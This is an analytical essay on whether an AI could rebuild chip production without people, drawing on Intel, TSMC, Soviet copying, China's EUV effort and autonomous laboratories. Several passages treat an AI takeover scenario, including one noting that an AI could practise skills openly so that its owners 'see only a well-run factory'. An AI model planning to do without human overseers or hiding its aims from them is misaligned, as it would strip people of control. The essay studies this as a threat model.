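Chipmakers face Fogbank's problem every time they open a new fab, because a process with hundreds of steps may depend on details that nobody has identified. From the late 1980s, Intel developed a policy called "Copy Exactly" so that it wouldn't have to guess which details mattered. Intel perfects a process in one fab and then reproduces in the others everything that might affect the result, including the machines, their settings, the chemicals and even the pipework. An engineer who wants to change something has to make the case for changing it at every site.

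Intel checks the copy in stages, starting with what goes into each machine, then how the machine behaves, then the measurements on the wafer, and finally the yield. If the wafers differ, the engineers look for an earlier difference that they missed, which they can do without a theory of why the process works. Before Copy Exactly, each site had more freedom to tune the process, and new fabs tended to lag behind the first. Intel says the policy brought new fabs up to matching yields much faster.

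Copying a working factory can transfer knowledge that nobody has put into words, because much of it is built into the machines and their arrangement. This method ought to suit an AI, which could compare two factories more thoroughly than any team of engineers, but the AI would need a working factory to copy. Intel also sent engineers from its new fabs to work alongside the people who had developed the process, rather than relying on the equipment alone.

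TSMC had the same problem when it moved a process from Taiwan to its first fab in Arizona. In 2023 it postponed the start of production there from 2024 to 2025, and its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed a shortage of workers with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory. The company flew in experienced technicians from Taiwan, where it had already sent hundreds of its new American engineers to train, many of them for a year or more.

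In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, then head of TSMC's American business, said that the yield, or share of working chips, in Arizona's early production was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. In January 2025 the chief executive, C. C. Wei, said only that the two were comparable. Both statements come from the company, and TSMC had already run the process in Taiwan for years. Still, they count against the idea that chipmaking skill is tied to one place. The shortage of skilled people delayed the Arizona fab but did not leave it with a lower yield. TSMC achieved this by moving people, as the laser laboratories had done, so Arizona is little evidence of how a fab would fare with the documents alone.

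### If the people vanished

Lee imagined everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, including the people TSMC moved, and guessed that restarting the fabs might then take decades. He was thinking of thousands of people in Taiwan who know very specific things, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a certain problem.

The settings would be the easiest part to recover. Modern fabs run on stored recipes and their machines log what they do, so the newcomers could read most of the settings off the computers. They would not know what to change when a machine drifted or a new batch of chemicals behaved differently from the last. Decades seems a long time to learn this, given that the machines would be intact and the newcomers could measure every bad wafer. Collins's electrodes took one group months and Fogbank took years, but each was a single problem. A fab with hundreds of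 steps might have many such problems at once, and in Lee's scenario the equipment makers' staff have vanished too, so the newcomers could not ask them for help. Nobody has the data to turn his guess into an estimate.

Cotra has two replies. The first is that AI systems would already have the vanished workers' knowledge, because companies would have trained them on the work. She has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and adjusts according to how well they turn out. Automating the Taiwanese engineer's job is profitable, so she expects someone to do it. Her second reply is that AIs may become good enough at learning in general to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

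Lee doubts that the profit is as large as it sounds. A fab without staff would save thousands of salaries, but he asks whether it would run much faster. He suspects that most routine tasks in a fab are already automated, and that the staff are there to fix the machines. Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, pointed out that companies trying to build fabs in the United States complain of a shortage of trained people. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can supply. What happened in Arizona supports Collier and Cotra, because a company that has to fly in its technicians would pay a good deal for a system that already knew their trade.

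The incentive to train an AI is weaker further up the supply chain, as Collier also pointed out. Chipmakers have good reason to train one on the steps that limit their output, but a firm that makes a minor chemical or fitting, with a few dozen staff and a handful of customers, has much less. Fogbank was a product of this sort, with a single customer and long gaps in demand. Cotra expects general-purpose robots that have learned from a very wide range of physical tasks to take over such work. Even then, the robots would need some source for the knowledge of each small trade, so her first reply depends on her second.

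An AGI, defined as an AI that could do essentially all remote work, would already have to be good at acquiring unwritten skill, because remote workers need tacit knowledge too. A programmer who joins a company has to learn how its old software misbehaves and what its customers want, and finds little of this in any document. The AI would also have an advantage over any human apprentice, because many copies could practise at once, and developers could duplicate a copy that had mastered a job as often as they liked. The written and filmed record may also be missing less than the objection assumes, though no one has measured this.

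This is convincing as a claim about ability. It also means that an AI workforce would not lose a skill through retirement, as happened with Fogbank, provided it had the skill to begin with and kept the copies. But an AI that can learn a trade still has to learn it. AI Impacts makes the same point about bodies, noting that most people have hands that can do everything hands do, yet still find particular skills hard to learn. The first copy has to get its experience somewhere, and part of what it learns may apply only to one machine in one building.

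An AI could gain some of that experience without physical access, by reading private logs over a network and questioning the experts. The laboratories Collins studied got part of what they needed by telephone, and an engineer with a camera could have shown an AI where the capacitor went. An AI can also advise unskilled people, which researchers have tested with laboratory novices. Cotra's first reply requires someone to put sensors, cameras and eventually robot arms into working factories and let the AI practise there. The factories' owners would have to agree to this before the people vanish.

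Relearning by trial requires the most resources, including a working plant, materials, power, and time for wafers to pass through the plant. Running more copies of the AI would not make the wafers move faster. A fab can test many guesses at once by treating the wafers in a batch differently, and software already uses the results to tune some process recipes. But when each guess depends on the result of the last, and that result can be seen only in a finished chip, ten rounds of six months take five years.

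AI Impacts argues that a cautious AI would want to test all these skills before it risked doing without people, and that the testing would be easier for people to detect than deception. The argument is good if the AI has to practise in secret. But if chipmakers are paying the AI to do the work, it can practise openly, and its owners will see only a well-run factory.

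## How long do states take to rebuild a technology they are cut off from?

Governments have several times tried to build a technology that foreign firms would not sell them. These attempts are the closest thing to a test of what clever people, money and stolen designs can achieve without the original suppliers. The Soviet atomic bomb was one such attempt, but a country needs relatively few bombs, and an old design still works. Chips are a harder case because industry uses millions of them and keeps replacing them with better ones.

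### Copying American chips

In the early 1960s Boris Malin, a Soviet semiconductor specialist, came home from a year of study in Pennsylvania with an SN-51, a Texas Instruments chip that was one of the first integrated circuits on sale in the United States. CPU Shack's *Soviet’s First Planar Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints an account in which Alexander Shokin, the official in charge of Soviet microelectronics, called Malin and other engineers to his office, put the chip under his microscope and gave the order "Copy it".

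The Soviet Union was still copying Western technology two decades later. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, a white paper published by the US Defense Department in September 1985, reports that the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. Under one programme, spies and buyers obtained single items for engineers to take apart, such as a machine for testing memory chips. Under another, trading companies and intelligence officers brought in equipment in larger numbers for use on production lines. The first programme alone had about half a billion roubles a year to spend in the late 1970s, across all the military industries.

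The Defense Department wanted Western countries to guard their technology better, so it had a reason to stress how much they had lost. Some of its information came from internal Soviet documents, and the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* warns that the officials who wrote them may have exaggerated their successes to impress their superiors.

Still, the imports seem to have helped. In the détente years of the 1970s the Soviet Union was more than a decade behind in computers and microelectronics, according to *The Farewell Dossier* (2008), an article on the espionage programme. By late 1984 the lag was four to six years for microprocessors and three to five for memory chips, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The earlier figure is a broad judgement, while the CIA compared the dates on which each country first delivered equivalent products, so the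 improvement may be smaller than it looks. The CIA thought that accounting for quality and quantity would add at least several years to the lag, and it expected the American lead to grow slightly over the rest of the decade.

Quantity was the bigger Soviet weakness. Firms outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected, on fragmentary evidence, that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Low output probably also held back yields. American manufacturers attributed much of their high yield to volume, which let them quickly find the steps that spoiled the most chips. Soviet designers partly worked around this by building processors from several simpler chips, even in types of circuit where Western firms considered this too inefficient.

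Even a complete factory did not always help. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, that made computer memory out of wire plated with a magnetic film. The deal included enough documentation to build more such plants. The factory was rated to make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The CIA's report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. An AI that took over a chip factory could have the same trouble once it used up the old suppliers' materials.

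The CIA blamed the general lag mostly on the way the Soviet Union was run. Central planners could not react quickly when a design changed, so new products ran short of parts. Managers had to meet quotas and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy kept institutes from learning what others were doing, so they repeated one another's work. Officials restricted access to computers because they feared people would use them against the regime. By 1987, when the CIA published *Advancing Soviet Technologies*, Mikhail Gorbachev was urging scientists and factories to narrow the gap.

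Copying Western designs may also have set the Soviet Union back. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a history of Soviet computing, suggests that original Soviet hardware peaked as early as 1968 with the BESM-6, which outperformed all but the most powerful Western computers of its day. The country later modelled its main line of large computers on IBM's. Anyone who copies a finished product starts late, and the original maker keeps improving its technology in the meantime. The Soviet version of one American processor chip, AMD's 2901, appeared six years after the original. The CIA acknowledged that Soviet engineers had made progress, but thought that faster progress in the West and Japan had "overwhelmed" it. Original designs might not have done better, since the same factories would have had to make them.

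### Copying an American bomber

Under Stalin, the same country had taken two years to copy one of the world's most advanced aircraft. Four American B-29 bombers had come down in the Soviet Far East during the Second World War, and the Soviet government kept them. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's engineers took one bomber apart and measured, weighed and photographed each piece. They kept a second for reference and a third for test flights. Hundreds of factories then learned to make the parts. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, and by 1950 the Soviet air force had more than 270.

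Stalin wanted an exact copy of the B-29, as Intel does with its new fabs, because a change to one part would force changes to others. But the B-29's aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick (about 1.59 millimetres), and Soviet mills rolled sheet in metric sizes. The engineers instead used sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick, according to Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023). They had to work out how strong each part needed to be before choosing a slightly thicker or thinner piece, and they cut the official safety margins to avoid more redesign. Soviet industry also had to start producing alloys it had never made. The aircraft's weight still came out within 1% of the target.

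Tupolev also substituted Soviet cannon and a Soviet engine. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that the engine's cylinders resembled those of an American model that Soviet factories already built under licence. The hardest part to copy was the remote-control system that aimed the guns. It used analogue computers and many components unknown to Soviet industry, but the engineers copied it too.

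Shokin and Tupolev both had a working specimen, but an aircraft reveals much more about how to make it than a chip does. An engineer can measure an aircraft's pump and analyse its alloy. A microscope shows the pattern on a finished chip but little about the hundreds of steps that produced it. Tupolev could also draw on an aircraft industry that had led the world in large bombers in the 1930s.

The bomber was not so much quicker to copy than the chips, though. The Tu-4 first flew almost three years after the B-29 entered combat, while the AMD chip took six years to copy. But a three-year-old bomber design was still useful, and nobody expected Tupolev to double its performance every couple of years. An AI that needed only to keep itself running would be in a similar position, since it could manage with chips well behind the best. If it needed better technology than everyone else's, it would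 have Shokin's problem of trying to catch up with chips that kept improving.

### China without EUV

China is now trying to build its own versions of chipmaking technology it cannot buy. The Soviet Union failed at this, but China has a far stronger electronics industry than the Soviet Union had. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners out of China. In 2019 it barred American firms from supplying Huawei without a licence, and in 2022 it imposed broad controls on exports of chipmaking technology to China. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the scanners, has never sold one to a customer in China.

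Chinese fabs have got further without EUV than many people expected. They use older machines that print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which a film of water focuses more finely, and they expose the same layer several times to make smaller features. Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* describes one result, the Kirin 9030 Pro, a phone processor that Huawei designed and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, made. It was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared its performance to that of a three-year-old flagship Android phone.

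Most of China's advanced production is still at around 7 nanometres, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. The number names a generation of chips, not the size of any part, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process is three generations newer. Each extra exposure adds cost and another chance of error, and an industry official told the newspaper that the economics "simply don't work". SMIC nevertheless more than doubled its profit in the third quarter of 2026, on record revenue of $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Much of the extra demand was for simpler chips such as controllers, so the figures don't show that the advanced ones are profitable, though they suggest that SMIC can afford to make some at a loss.

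These fabs also depend on foreign suppliers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese customers had little incentive to develop alternatives while they could get ASML's products (VietTimes, *Trung Quốc hé lộ “trái tim” của cỗ máy EUV*). China has only just begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which print through water. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) describes this as a step towards limited commercial use. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography production at five machines a year, compared with 130 for ASML. Other kinds of equipment are easier to replace. *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* (Soha) quotes a Bernstein Research forecast that Chinese firms will supply 52% of the country's market for wafer-processing equipment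 in 2028, up from an estimated 28% in 2026.

### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. In October 2026, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

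Many of the builders were former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting chip experts from abroad since 2019, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About a hundred recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera at each desk films them. The project thus gets tacit knowledge as the British laser laboratories did, by bringing in people who already have it. The footage also records manual skills that an AI might one day learn from.

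Optics are the main obstacle. The team has struggled to get mirrors as good as ZEISS's. After failing to match the size of ASML's scanner, it built one many times larger to increase the power. A research institute in Changchun eventually got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which still needs a lot of refinement.

The Chinese government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. That would be eleven years after the 2019 recruitment drive, and the work would have involved thousands of engineers. ASML told Reuters that it first had a working prototype of the technology in 2001, before its 2010 scanner, and that commercial chips followed only in 2019. China's timeline may look much shorter, but it ends with a few working chips from a prototype, which are easier to make than chips for sale.

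Outside experts disagree more about when China will build an EUV machine than about whether it can. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, had no doubt that it was technically feasible, and said it helps China that commercial EUV already exists. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told The Korea Herald in April 2026 that China could probably demonstrate a machine once, but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. He mentioned the masks and resists that must work with the machine, and the decades of experience that go into controlling stray particles. Fouquet said in October that China still had a very long way to go, although he has an obvious interest in saying so.

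The most recent hardware shown publicly supports the slower forecasts. In October 2026 a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source in Shanghai, but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of over 15 watts, a small fraction of what ASML's scanners needed for volume production. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* adds that Langdao probably measured the power at the plasma, before the losses that occur when a mirror collects the light. ASML's early demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, measured after those losses. Langdao expects to bring the source to market in three to five years. The secret project in Shenzhen may be further along.

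About 90% of the EUV light source's components are Chinese. A member of the company's staff explained in UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟* that the rest are mainly key parts it has trouble importing. Chinese firms can make those parts too, but their versions are less stable. Yudkowsky's machine that could make 99% of itself had a similar problem, because it still needed the remaining 1% from elsewhere.

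### The price of doing everything at home

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* is a 2021 report by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers. It estimated that if each of the world's main regions were to make all its own chips, they would need at least $1 trillion of extra investment up front, and chips would then cost 35% to 65% more. The SIA commissioned the report, and its members sell worldwide, so they had a reason to want self-sufficiency to look expensive.

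Even if the trillion-dollar figure is right, it is a smaller obstacle for an AI than it seems, because it covers several complete supply chains and an AI would need only one. It is also only about eighteen times TSMC's planned capital spending for 2026. But money helps only if someone can supply what is needed. China has been willing to pay almost anything for EUV optics and still cannot get good enough ones.

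### How far the comparison holds

The Soviet Union and China started with far more than an isolated AI would have, including mines, power stations, universities and millions of workers. China also had one of the world's largest electronics industries. Neither country was ever completely cut off. The Soviet Union smuggled in thousands of machines, and China could hire ASML's retired engineers and buy its old equipment at auction. If an effort on that scale needs a decade or more to replace one kind of machine, an AI with no human help should need longer, unless it has advantages that a government lacks.

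An AI would have some advantages over these states. Because its copies can share a skill, it would not need to hire engineers away from other companies one at a time. Copies with the same goals could also tell one another everything, whereas Huawei keeps its chip teams so isolated that they do not know what the others are working on, a handicap the CIA also saw in the Soviet Union. Most of the other failings on the CIA's list, such as quotas, timid managers and fear of computers, have no obvious counterpart in a population of AIs. If those failings were the main cause of the Soviet lag, an AI might have got much more out of the same factories.

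An AI that thought faster might have worked out sooner what was wrong with the wire in Yerevan, but somebody would still have had to refine purer metal. ZEISS's mirrors would still take months to machine. An AI with one small plant would also produce few chips, as the Soviets did, and so have few failed ones to learn from. And copies of a single AI may all overlook the same problem, whereas rival laboratories would at least make different mistakes.

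How much this matters depends on how many chips the AI needs. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union, despite its backwardness, had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, but that other users would face shortages and delays. An AI that needed chips only for itself would not have to supply consumers, but it would still have to make enough to replace its own processors as they failed.

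## How much can be worked out by computation alone?

Thinking faster than people would help an AI much more if it could calculate what an experiment would show instead of running it. How often it could do so depends on how much it can learn from data people have already collected and how well it can simulate what nobody has measured.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky thinks that human scientists waste nearly all the information in their data. In his story *That Alien Message*, the stars begin to flicker in a code. Earth, where the average IQ is 140 and people of Einstein's ability are common, receives about four million bits in six weeks and then waits ten years for the next batch. Each batch is one frame of a film from another universe, and by the third frame people have worked out most of the laws of motion there. They later realise the senders are slow and not very bright. The humans talk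 their way onto the senders' internet, read some physics papers, and get laboratories there to make proteins that assemble into tiny machines. All this takes three days by the senders' clock.

Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that data limit what anyone can conclude, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But each further bit can halve them again, so twenty fully informative bits could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a webcam frame contains millions of bits.

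Most of those bits are not informative, though. As Yudkowsky himself says, a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, worked through the example in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, while a light breeze pushes on each of them several billion times harder. On film they fall side by side without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Measuring the attraction between objects in a laboratory takes a deliberate experiment. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, an extremely delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. The apple and the grass in titotal's own illustrations were computer graphics,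 made with software that did not include Newton's or Einstein's gravity.

titotal was attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. Yudkowsky said only that the superintelligence would think of the theory, and mathematicians did invent the geometry behind general relativity before Einstein had a use for it. But someone who wants to build a machine needs to know which theory is true, and there titotal's objection holds. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story learn from the aliens' experiments and use the aliens' laboratories. An AI on Earth would also start from the whole scientific literature and not from a webcam, so the apple says little about how many new experiments it would need.

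### Thinkism

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could figure out how the human body works just by reading every published paper and thinking about it, because the experiments done so far don't contain the answer. Cells have a slow metabolism that no one can speed up, so experiments on them take days, months or years. Kelly also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He expects AI to speed up discovery a good deal, but not to produce instant results.

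He also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. A simulation can run faster than the real process only if it leaves something out, and someone then has to wait for real-world results to see whether the omission matters. This is true, but omissions are often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its mass, shape and motion.

Kelly is less convincing about the literature, because he does not show that people have already drawn most of the conclusions it supports. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A better reader might have seen the possibility sooner, though biologists spent some of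 those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR did.

Amodei takes a position between Yudkowsky's and Kelly's. He uses the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning how much one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. A laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei's other limits on what intelligence can add are the speed of the outside world, the unpredictability of complex systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Over time, intelligence can get round some of these limits. It might lead to a better collider, or to a way of studying in a dish what used to require a live animal.

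In biology, he expects the returns to be high. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress, and that with many more talented researchers the rate of such discoveries could be at least ten times higher. He points out that a few people make many of these discoveries, often in small projects that others thought unpromising. This suggests that skill matters, but the tenfold figure is a guess by someone whose company sells AI. The AI he describes would also run experiments through laboratory robots or human assistants, so his estimate assumes access to laboratories and doesn't cover how far science could go without them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that shortages of training data would slow very rapid AI progress but not stop it.

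### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Simulation works best when people know the system's equations and starting state, and the system is small or simple. Chip designers, for example, test a circuit's logic in software long before a fab makes the chip. Manufacturing problems are harder to find this way.

One reason is that the equations for atoms and electrons, which physicists have known for about a century, take an enormous amount of computation to solve exactly. To describe *n* interacting particles that each have two possible states, a computer may need to store 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra particle doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only ten more particles.

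Chemists therefore use approximations. The most common one for materials, density functional theory (DFT), typically takes eight times as much computation when the number of atoms doubles, so a computer a thousand times more powerful can handle only ten times as many atoms. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) gives the routine limit for simulating moving atoms with DFT as hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A cube of silicon ten nanometres wide has about 50,000 atoms, and one minute of etching is around a hundred billion times longer than the period such a simulation covers. Neural networks trained on DFT results can simulate more atoms for longer, but they add another layer of approximation.

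According to *Advancements and challenges in inverse lithography technology* (2025), chipmakers widely use "black-box" models of etching, which fit a curve to measured results without simulating the physics. These models can predict results between two measured settings, but somebody has to process wafers to get the measurements.

Computing power also doesn't help if a simulation starts from the wrong ingredients. Anyone who had simulated the production of Fogbank, the American warhead material, from the official recipe would have left out the impurity that made it work. Chips are also very sensitive to impurities. An AI could simulate a process with a thousand possible contaminants to see which ones reproduced a fault. That would tell it what to look for, but it would still need a sample and an instrument to find out which one was there.

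In chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the starting state soon ruins the forecast. If the error doubles every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand. Amodei expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can now. Engineers usually avoid the problem by building things that behave predictably, or by measuring and correcting errors as they arise, as ASML's scanners do with the position of the wafer. Such correction works without a long forecast, but it needs sensors and motors.

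### Does complexity theory limit what an AI can do?

Some writers have argued that steeply rising difficulty limits AI in general. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems get much harder as they get bigger, and that designing minds is probably one of them. Suppose the effort needed to design a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could put in twice the effort, but the result would be only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team (√2 ≈ 1.4), or about 70% as intelligent as the AI. Each generation would be less capable than the last, so there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

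The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that theorems about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, which an AI would rarely need. One such problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. Mathematicians have nevertheless found the shortest route for one list of 85,900 cities, and a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible for another list of 1,904,711. Complexity theory also doesn't account for the speed and amount of hardware. And an AI can sometimes change the problem to an easier one, as warehouse owners do when they stick barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their position.

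This is a persuasive answer to Naam, but it does not show that an AI could skip experiments. A computer can check its own approximate answer to a route problem by adding up the route's length and calculating how much shorter any route could possibly be. In chemistry, often the only way to check an approximation is to make the substance and measure it.

### Proteins and crystals

One of Naam's examples was protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Simulating the folding atom by atom takes a huge amount of computation. AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google's DeepMind, predicts the final shape without simulating the process. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose shapes experimenters had measured but not yet published, most of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements. DeepMind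 has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971, rather than deriving these shapes from the laws of physics. Experimenters had obtained most of the measured structures by growing a crystal of the protein and passing X-rays through it, which could take months or years for a single protein. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, which biologists had found by sequencing genes. It could replace many new experiments because people had already done half a century of similar ones.

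An AI would inherit that archive. The nearest equivalent in chipmaking is in the private records of equipment makers and fabs, and there may be no archive for something that nobody has built. Some people see protein design as a route to new kinds of machine, but protein designers still have to make and test their designs.

For crystals, computers can produce much of the training data. GNoME, the DeepMind project that Merchant and colleagues describe, searched for stable crystals. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of competing crystals made from the same elements has lower energy. The project began with about 69,000 materials from a database. A neural network estimated the energy of candidate crystals, DFT calculations checked the promising ones, and the results were added to the network's training data. At first, fewer than 6% of the crystals that the network predicted to be stable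 passed the check, but after six rounds more than 80% did. GNoME found 381,000 new stable crystals, compared with about 48,000 known before.

Experimenters working independently had already made 736 of GNoME's structures. These matches are evidence that the predictions are sound, but they cover only about 0.2% of the 381,000 predicted structures. The calculations also describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, and do not provide a method for making them.

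### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, California, set out to make some of these predicted materials. Software chooses the experiments, and robots mix powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and record how it scatters X-rays. Software then identifies the product from the X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product is the intended material, the software chooses another recipe.

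Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, report that their laboratory, the A-Lab, ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. By their corrected count, it made 36 of its 57 target materials. The first recipes, which came from models trained on published work, produced 30 of the 36. Software that learned from the A-Lab's own results found better recipes for nine targets, including the six that the first recipes had failed to produce.

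Eleven of the 17 clear failures involved reactions that were too slow. The researchers reground some of these samples by hand and heated them to a higher temperature, which produced two more of the target materials. A chemist would have known to try this, but the A-Lab's software did not have the option. Three other failures were probably caused by errors in the calculations that had predicted the materials would be stable. Running the same method on a larger computer would have repeated those errors, which came to light when the lab tried to make the materials.

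The original paper claimed 41 new materials out of 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. GNoME and similar databases model crystals as if each element had its own fixed places. In real crystals, two elements often share the same places at random, and about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. X-rays may not show the difference, because elements with similar numbers of electrons scatter them almost equally. Leeman and colleagues also found that the software had misidentified most of the products, some of which were mixtures of known compounds.

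Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, defended the results but agreed that a human could analyse the samples better. He said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to Chemistry World. In a January 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues acknowledged that the materials were new to the A-Lab's software but "not necessarily new to science". They had reanalysed the data by hand and stood by 36 of the 40 reported successes, calling the other four inconclusive. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) describes an automatic search of a crystal database that took a few seconds and found close matches for all 43 materials the A-Lab had reported, counting partial successes. Two matches had exactly the same composition as the A-Lab's product.

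Part of the dispute is about definitions, since Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success. The critics were right about novelty. Their criticism of the software matters more for an AI working without people, because the A-Lab used its own reading of each result to choose the next experiment. If it mistook a familiar compound for the target, it would stop trying to make the target. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) takes the dispute as evidence that physical experiments do not remove errors of interpretation, and recommends independent replication. An AI could also analyse its samples with several instruments if it had them.

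### Tuning an etch

A-Lab could run hundreds of experiments because each needed only a little powder and a few hours in a furnace. A test on a silicon wafer costs more than a thousand dollars, so engineers often develop a new chipmaking step with only about a hundred tests, though there may be trillions of possible combinations of pressure, power, temperature and gas flow. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, measured how well people and algorithms can develop a process with so little data.

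The researchers turned the problem into a game. A simulator, calibrated with real data, showed what each recipe would do to a virtual wafer, and the player had to find one that etched a deep, narrow hole of the right shape. Testing each recipe cost a notional $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of working. Three senior engineers, three junior engineers and three people with no relevant experience played. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000.

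Three algorithms using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for choosing expensive experiments, each made 100 attempts. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the expert. One of the others cost $739,000 when the researchers let it run to the end. The algorithms did far better when they took over from the expert partway. The expert made rapid progress at first but slowed when several measurements had to be right at the same time, and the algorithms were more efficient at that stage. The best combination had a median cost of $52,000. Handing over earlier left the algorithm with too little guidance, and handing over later meant paying for the expert's weaker guesses.

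The algorithms in this game had no built-in knowledge of plasma, whereas an AI that had read the textbooks would have some. Kanarik and colleagues expect that building in such knowledge would let the computer take over sooner. But all six engineers had PhDs in the physical sciences, and the senior ones still needed only about half as much money as the junior ones to make the same progress. This suggests that the senior engineers had learned something from practice that they hadn't learned from their degrees, though the evidence is weak because each group had only three people.

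The game also left out some of the difficulties of working with real wafers. Incoming wafers, measuring instruments and machines all vary, and the researchers used a simulator partly because this variation would have made the results hard to interpret. If the simulator had been accurate enough for production, Lam could have found the recipe in software without using up wafers.

### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

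Most autonomous laboratories work much like the A-Lab. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the software picks an experiment that should improve its model, translates it into instructions for the machines, analyses the result and updates the model. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (2026) describes one system, first reported in 2021, that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. The group that built it later built another system, which varied ten settings in the production of a different type of solar cell and reached an efficiency of over 23%.

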